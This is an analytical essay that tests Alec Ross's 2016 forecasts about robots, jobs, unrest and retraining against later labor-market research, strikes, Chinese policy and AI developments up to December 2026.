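In *Generative AI and the Future of Work*, their 2023 reappraisal, Frey and Osborne replied that counting a job's tasks fails to predict automation when engineers redesign the work. Lamplighters carried ladders and torches, but cities replaced them without building a robot that could climb a lamppost. They installed electric lights, which at first had individual switches that a child could work, and later controlled whole streets from substations. A count of the lamplighter's tasks would have made the job look safe.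 This is a good objection to the 9 percent estimate, but it also weakens every estimate based on present-day tasks, including their own.

In 2013 they had thought creative work, social work and physical work in messy surroundings would stay with people. Ten years later they thought AI could potentially do almost any task that people do remotely, including much social work, and could produce creative work that recombines existing ideas. They expected telemarketers, travel agents and call center operators to vanish. Driving and other physical work looked safer from automation, because an error in traffic can kill someone, while an invented reference in an essay does little harm. Ross had given much the same reason for expecting driverless cars to spread slowly.

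Frey and Osborne expected generative AI to bring writers, designers and programmers more competition instead of mass job losses. They compared it to satellite navigation, which let people who didn't know a city drive for Uber. The number of drivers didn't fall, but their hourly earnings dropped by about 10 percent when Uber arrived. The comparison depends on AI staying at roughly the level of an average worker. They thought this likely because training data and money would limit further progress, but that prediction soon proved wrong.

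### How intelligent Ross expected machines to become

Ross defines the singularity as the point when artificial intelligence matches or surpasses human intelligence. He reports that the mathematician Vernor Vinge expected it by 2023 and the futurist Ray Kurzweil by 2045, and that believers pointed to the steady growth of computing power. Skeptics, he writes, held that software could not reach that point without a detailed understanding of the human brain, which scientists lacked. "Weak" AI, which specializes in one function, was advancing exponentially, but "strong" AI, with humanlike cognition, only linearly. Ross adds that Watson, the IBM computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, didn't really think and was basically a search engine with a large database.

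Ross doesn't say who is right. The contrast between exponential and linear progress appears in the middle of the skeptics' arguments, without supporting measurements, and it is hard to tell how far he agrees with it. His own view is that robotics stood where the Internet had been twenty years earlier, and that within most of our lifetimes lifelike robots may walk the streets with us and work in the next cubicle.

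Language models overcame the skeptics' obstacle without any breakthrough in brain science. Engineers train a large neural network to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, then adjust it with feedback on its answers. The line between weak and strong AI has blurred, since a single model can now review a contract, write software and answer customers. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, that he had found with the company's AI model Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, November 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Frey and Osborne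 had put the automation risk for mathematicians at 4.7 percent because the work demands so much creativity. The proof shows that creativity of this kind no longer protects mathematicians in the way the estimate assumed. It doesn't show that they are about to lose their jobs, because Alpöge guided the approach until Claude outpaced him near the end, by his own account in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

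Ross expected manual and mental abilities to advance together, in a robot that could work at a desk. Instead, machines learned desk work before manual work, and they didn't need a robot body to do it.

### What payroll records show about office work

The best-known evidence on jobs since then comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), who used monthly records on millions of workers from ADP, a large American payroll company, and ranked occupations by how much of the work language models could do. After accounting for anything that affected a whole firm, they found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 13 percent in the most exposed occupations relative to less exposed ones. Employment of young software developers fell by nearly 20 percent from its peak in late 2022. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew.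 The losses were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them do the tasks. Pay hardly changed.

Comparing workers within a firm avoids blaming AI when a company is simply shrinking, but the company may still be cutting back on young programmers in particular, and critics have pointed out that there were other reasons to do so. Technology firms had hired heavily during the pandemic, and interest rates began to rise in 2022, before most employers could have made much use of ChatGPT. *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (Budget Lab at Yale, 2025) found no sign of unusual disruption in the mix of American occupations in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and found effects on earnings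 and hours close to zero. These results can all be true, because people in their early twenties in exposed jobs are a small part of any workforce.

Payroll numbers can fall because firms dismiss people or because they stop replacing those who leave. Lichtinger and Hosseini (2025) tried to separate the two in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, using résumé and job-posting data on 62 million workers at 285,000 American firms. Junior employment fell at firms that adopted generative AI compared with firms that didn't, mainly because the adopters slowed hiring rather than because more workers left. Strictly speaking, the people who weren't hired were not displaced. They are like the young people in the West Virginia coal towns of the 1950s, who never got the jobs that machines had taken over.

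Evidence from call centers complicates Ross's warning to the mediocre. Christopher Stanton, a Harvard economist, explained in the Harvard Gazette's *Will your job survive AI?* (2025) that when call centers introduced AI assistants, the weakest performers improved the most. By filling gaps in novices' knowledge, an assistant should make them more attractive to hire. But it may also let experienced workers manage without novices, and the hiring figures suggest that some firms have chosen to hire fewer of them. By mid-2025, Stanton had seen no data pointing to overall employment losses. He recalled that a few years earlier people had debated whether to stop training radiologists, who are now as busy as ever, partly because imaging became cheaper.

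*Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Fortune, December 2026) reported that a quarter of US businesses used AI, according to Census Bureau survey figures, but that more than 60 percent of computing and publishing firms did. Any loss of office jobs should therefore appear in those industries first, and national averages could hide it for some time.

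## Unrest, safety nets and retraining

Ross expected protest and labor movements to form against robots in the 2020s, as they had against free trade agreements in the 1990s. He thought people would be angrier and more frightened if the robots looked lifelike. In an interview with Financial Sense, an investment website, he said labor movements might push back. The site compared what might follow to the actions of the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machinery in the 1810s.

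### Baltimore and the threshing machines

Ross says he got a glimpse of this future in Baltimore, where he lived. In April 2015 Freddie Gray, a 25-year-old Black man, died of injuries suffered in police custody, and some of the protests that followed turned violent. The media portrayed the protests as being about race and police brutality. Ross writes that people in Baltimore knew they were about more than that, because Black working-class families had been "globalized and automated out of jobs".

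Baltimore did lose its industry. The Sparrows Point steelworks, which employed about 30,000 people in the late 1950s, closed in 2012. But policing explains the timing and target of the protests much better than the loss of industry does. The US Justice Department reported in 2016 that Baltimore's officers made 44 percent of their pedestrian stops in two small, mostly Black districts with 11 percent of the population. In about five years, officers had stopped 410 people at least ten times each, and 95 percent of them were Black. Fewer than 4 percent of all stops led to a citation or an arrest.

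Baltimore also had riots in 1968, after the assassination of Martin Luther King, when the steelworks still employed tens of thousands of people. Lost jobs may well have made the 2015 unrest worse, but the protesters made no demands about machines.

England in 1830 would have been a better example. Farm laborers there burned barns and smashed threshing machines, which had taken much of their winter work. Caprettini and Voth (2020) found in *Rage against the Machines* that parishes with the machines were about twice as likely to riot. The machines caused less unrest where laborers could find factory work nearby. These findings support both Ross's fear and his remedy, although threshing machines, unlike some robots, did not resemble people.

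### The disputes since 2023

Several recent labor disputes have concerned automation at least in part.

| Dispute | Machines at issue | Also at issue | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hollywood writers, 2023 | Software that writes scripts | Streaming pay, staffing | Studios agreed not to make writers use AI |
| Hollywood actors, 2023 | Digital copies of performers | Streaming pay | Studios agreed to get consent and pay for copies |
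| East and Gulf Coast dockworkers, 2024 | Automated port equipment | Wages | Raises of 62 percent over six years, then limits on automation |
| Teamsters in California, 2023–24 | Driverless trucks | Road safety | The governor vetoed two bills requiring a person on board |
| Transport unions in New York, 2026 | Robotaxis | Road safety | The governor withdrew a plan to allow them outside New York City |
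| Hyundai Motor's Korean union, 2026 | Humanoid robots | Production moving to the United States | The union said no robot could come in without its agreement |

The Hollywood strikes were about software and at least as much about pay. The dockworkers' strike came closer to what Ross described, but it ended after three days, when the workers had secured a raise and left automation for later talks. Protesters in Los Angeles burned Waymo's driverless cars in June 2025, but they were protesting against immigration raids.

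Only the Hyundai dispute is about robots with a human shape, and it began before any of them had reached the union's factories. Ross thought East Asians would accept such robots more easily than Westerners. The Korean union's objection was about jobs, which a cultural liking for robots does nothing to protect. (The actors' dispute arguably fits his point about lifelike machines better, since a digital copy has the performer's own face.)

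None of this amounts to a movement like the one against free trade in the 1990s, and such a movement might be slow to form. Opponents of free trade had treaties to fight and a summit to protest, as tens of thousands of them did in Seattle in 1999. Automation spreads through the separate decisions of thousands of companies rather than by treaty, so unions have to fight it one contract at a time, and only about one American worker in ten belongs to a union.

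Many of the people with most reason to worry about AI have no union. *Who Will Actually Thrive in the Hybrid A.I.-Human Work Force* (Acemoglu, Mollick and colleagues, 2026) reports that graduates at several college commencements in May 2026 booed speakers who talked about AI. It is also hard to organize people around a loss they can't trace to a machine. Il Foglio's *Against the doomsayers on AI* (2026) notes that American companies attributed only 4.5 percent of the job cuts they announced in 2025 to AI. That figure leaves out people whom companies never hired.

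Ross made a better forecast in his March 2016 talk at the Carnegie Council, where he said, "Donald Trump is going to win West Virginia, period." Trump won about 68 percent of the vote there. Ross thought the anger behind Trump came from a "fairly legitimate place". He saw the same economic anxiety behind Bernie Sanders, Syriza in Greece and Marine Le Pen in France.

*Political Machinery* (Frey, Berger and Chen, 2018) found that support for Trump was higher in areas more exposed to industrial robots. It estimated that Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin if that exposure had not grown in the years before the election. Trump won the three states by fewer than 80,000 votes combined, so many other factors could also have changed the outcome there. Still, the result suggests that people who lose out to machines may vote against trade or immigration instead of protesting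 against robots. This makes Ross's forecast hard to test, because it can hardly fail if any unrest in a place that has lost jobs counts as a response to automation.

### The first job

Ross worries about restaurant robots partly because young people, women, minorities and people without a college degree hold a disproportionate share of jobs waiting tables, which he thinks they use as "a leg up in society". By his figures, half of American adults have worked in a restaurant, and a quarter had their first job in one. Youth unemployment was 12 percent, more than twice the national average. He asks how much harder it will be to get a first or second job if these entry-level jobs disappear.

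Ross's numbers show that restaurant work is common, but not that it helps people rise. To show that, he would need to compare people who waited tables with similar people who didn't. His question was still a good one, but so far it applies better to junior office jobs, where hiring has slowed at firms that use AI, than to restaurants.

### How China responded

Ross thinks China's leaders, who remember the Tiananmen uprising of 1989, care about stability above all and "don't want Baltimore-style protests". He says they are responding to automation by investing heavily in new industries and by moving people from the countryside into cities to keep factory labor cheap. About half the population was urban when he wrote, and he says the government wanted 70 percent by 2025, which would mean the "forced migration" of 250 million people in under a decade. He thinks this policy relies even more heavily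 on an old strategy. West Virginia's coal operators had also brought in one group of cheaper workers after another, until machines cost less than any of them.

China nearly reached the target, with about 68 percent of its people living in cities at the end of 2025. But the urban population grew by fewer than 200 million over the decade, partly because about 56 percent of people already lived in cities in 2015. The word "forced" is only partly right. Officials pushed many villagers off their land, but many others moved for better pay, and China's household registration system limited these migrants' access to city schools and services, which made it hard for them to settle.

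If China was trying to hold wages down, it failed. Average annual pay at larger urban employers doubled from about 62,000 yuan in 2015 to 124,000 in 2024, without adjusting for inflation. The investment in new industries worked much better, at least in robotics.

Ross was right that China's government is nervous about jobs. In August 2023 it stopped publishing the youth unemployment rate for several months, after the rate reached a record 21.3 percent. In December 2025 Beijing's labor authorities publicized an arbitration case in which a company had dismissed a worker because AI could do his job. The arbitrators ruled the dismissal illegal.

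### Who pays for the displaced

Ross wants societies to spend some of the wealth that robotics produces on a safety net and on "education and skills development for the displaced taxi drivers and waitresses". Displaced workers still have to eat and pay rent, and employers don't count those costs when they compare a robot's price with wages.

Ross could have taken this argument further by showing that the economy's gain from automation depends on displaced workers finding other work. Suppose a taxi driver costs a company $40,000 a year, and a driverless system can do the same work for $15,000. The company saves $25,000 a year. But while the driver is out of work, the economy gets the same rides as before and uses up $15,000 worth of equipment to provide them. It comes out ahead only once the driver produces more than $15,000 worth of something else a year.

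The chapter doesn't say who would pay or how much. A tax on robots would not pay for much retraining. Ross expected sales of industrial robots to reach $40 billion in 2020, so a 10 percent tax on every one sold in the world would raise $4 billion, or about $830 for each of the 4.8 million American drivers and waiters he considers at risk.

Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020) calculated in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* that the United States taxed labor at an effective rate of 25.5 to 33.5 percent, and equipment and software at about 5 percent after the tax cuts of 2017. Some employers may therefore replace a worker with a machine that is no cheaper before tax.

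Ross takes Northern Europe as his model and says many countries there are strengthening the safety net. Denmark, the usual example, spent about 2 percent of its national income on training and job placement around the time he wrote, compared with about 0.1 percent in the United States. But in 2010 Denmark cut the maximum period for unemployment benefits from four years to two.

### Does retraining work?

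*Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (Hyman, 2018) gives some of the best evidence on retraining. It studies Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal program that offered training and extended unemployment benefits to Americans who had lost their jobs to foreign competition, which is close to the package Ross proposes. Government investigators decided which groups of workers qualified, and some were more lenient than others. Cases were assigned to investigators largely by chance, so Hyman could compare similar workers who differed mainly in how lenient their investigator was.

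Retraining raised workers' earnings by about $50,000 in total over the following ten years. The benefit was large at first but faded to nothing by the end of the decade. It was greatest in the hardest-hit regions, where trainees were more likely to change industries or move away. Retraining can work, but people may need it more than once, especially if machines become able to do more jobs.

Ross groups jobs lost to offshoring with jobs lost to machines, but American policy treated them differently. Workers whose factory had moved to Mexico could qualify for the program, unlike miners replaced by machines. Congress let the program lapse for new applicants in July 2022.

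Ross seems doubtful about retraining older workers. He told the Aspen Institute that being told they need it is "hard medicine" for people in their forties or older. At the Carnegie Council he proposed reforming education so that young people would enter the workforce more resilient. When a questioner said that this was for the future and asked about the present, Ross said there was no "magic wand" for West Virginia. In the book, he promises taxi drivers and waitresses considerably more.

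Wage insurance might suit these older workers better. Under one version, the government paid displaced workers over 50 as much as half the difference between their old wage and a lower new one, with a limit of $10,000 over two years. Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, compared people just above and below the age cutoff. Eligible workers went back to work sooner and earned more over the following years, and the extra taxes and lower benefit payments covered the program's cost.

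In 2016 Ross thought a universal basic income was unlikely, partly because the United States couldn't afford a new entitlement while running large deficits. He would examine the safety net if unemployment rose from 4.9 percent to 8.9 or 11.9 percent. By then millions more people would be out of work, and governments take years to set up new programs. Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, argues for starting now, whether AI hollows out jobs, reshapes them gradually or creates new ones. Wage insurance fits this reasoning well because it costs little if few people lose their jobs. Retraining is riskier because someone has to guess which jobs will exist when the course ends.

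Ross told Mind Tools that he would love to see entrepreneurs develop insurance and personal pensions for people who work through apps such as Uber, with the platform companies contributing. He preferred this to regulation, but he didn't explain why the companies would contribute if they weren't required to.

### Which skills to teach

In his 2017 article for the Pew Charitable Trusts, Ross was more specific about the skills people would need. He thought the most resilient workers would combine technical and humanities skills, and listed emotional intelligence, creativity, critical thinking, communication and teaching as increasingly valuable. He also cited a World Economic Forum estimate that the next wave of automation would eliminate 7.1 million jobs and create 2.1 million.

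These figures undermine his advice. If only three jobs are created for every ten lost, even perfect training would leave most displaced workers without a new one. The estimate also fits badly with the Oxford figure of 47 percent, which he cites in the same article. That figure implies about 65 million high-risk jobs in the United States alone, while the Forum's 7.1 million covered fifteen large economies over five years, or fewer than one job in 200. The Forum has since reversed its outlook, and in 2025 it expected 92 million jobs to disappear worldwide by 2030 and 170 million to appear. Both Forum estimates rest heavily on surveys of employers, who have no special knowledge of jobs that don't exist yet.

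Such guesses can go badly wrong. Acemoglu and colleagues recount that many of 2026's graduates grew up hearing that learning to code would bring a six-figure salary, then entered a market where human programmers "look like an endangered species". Ross also recommended more computer science, though never on its own. His advice to combine skills is safer than "learn to code", but it is so broad that almost any outcome would fit it.

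### From robots to the social contract

*The Raging 2020s* (2021), Ross's next book, explains public anger differently. He set out its argument in an interview with Rastelli, in *Questi furiosi anni Venti*, published that March. He said people were furious because the social contract, the written and unwritten rules among governments, companies and citizens, had broken. Companies had become too powerful, he said, wages had stagnated, and he paid a smaller share of his income in tax than the researchers who worked on his book. He wanted companies to serve workers, customers and the environment as well as shareholders, and supported a global minimum tax on multinationals.

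The tax partly answers the question of who pays, which the 2016 chapter left open. More than 130 countries agreed on a 15 percent minimum in October 2021, a few weeks after the book came out. In January 2026, however, they agreed to exempt American multinationals from its main provisions. Those multinationals include most of the companies that profit from AI.

Since then Ross has talked more about growth than about displacement. In Creatori di Futuro's *Patetico il ruolo dell'Europa sull'Ai*, an interview that appears to date from 2024, he cited research suggesting that AI could add 1.5 percentage points a year to productivity growth for ten years. Compounded, that is about 16 percent more output per worker. If people didn't buy more, 14 percent fewer workers could produce the same amount, a possibility that would have worried Ross in 2016. He called Europe's emphasis on regulating AI "pathetic",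 though he accepted the need for reasonable rules. He said Europe needed fewer lawyers, politicians, philosophers and bureaucrats working on such rules, and more entrepreneurs, venture capitalists and engineers.

Ross has an interest in this. He was on the board of Amplo, a venture capital firm, by 2021, and Festivaletteratura's *Alec Ross*, a 2026 biography, lists him as a board partner at another, Collective Global. Such firms do well when young technology companies grow quickly. That is a reason to notice when he leaves displacement out of his argument, though it doesn't make him wrong about Europe, and he has kept calling for the largest technology companies to pay more tax.

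Ross's latest book, *The Italian Dream* (2026), treats distrust as Italy's main obstacle and proposes innovation, ambition and creativity, according to Globalist's *l’Italia ha bisogno di un sogno per tornare a credere nel futuro* (2026). He has also argued that Italy has a real chance in "physical AI", citing the robots in Walmart's warehouses, which he says come from Abruzzo. This is consistent with his 2016 view that countries that make and export robots would do best, and the warehouse workers who might be displaced by those robots are outside Italy.

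On December 3, 2026 Ross spoke about AI at a publishing conference in Milan, where researchers reported that Italian newspaper sales had fallen from 5.9 million to 1.2 million in twenty years. He said he feared natural stupidity more than artificial intelligence, and that AI could be either a bicycle or a wheelchair for journalism, according to Zazoom's *L’intelligenza artificiale può essere la bicicletta o la sedia a rotelle* (2026). He meant that it could help journalists do their work or limit their abilities. The comparison doesn't retract his 2016 argument, but it is about how journalists use AI. A reporter who uses it well can still lose her job if her editor decides that one reporter with AI can do the work of two.
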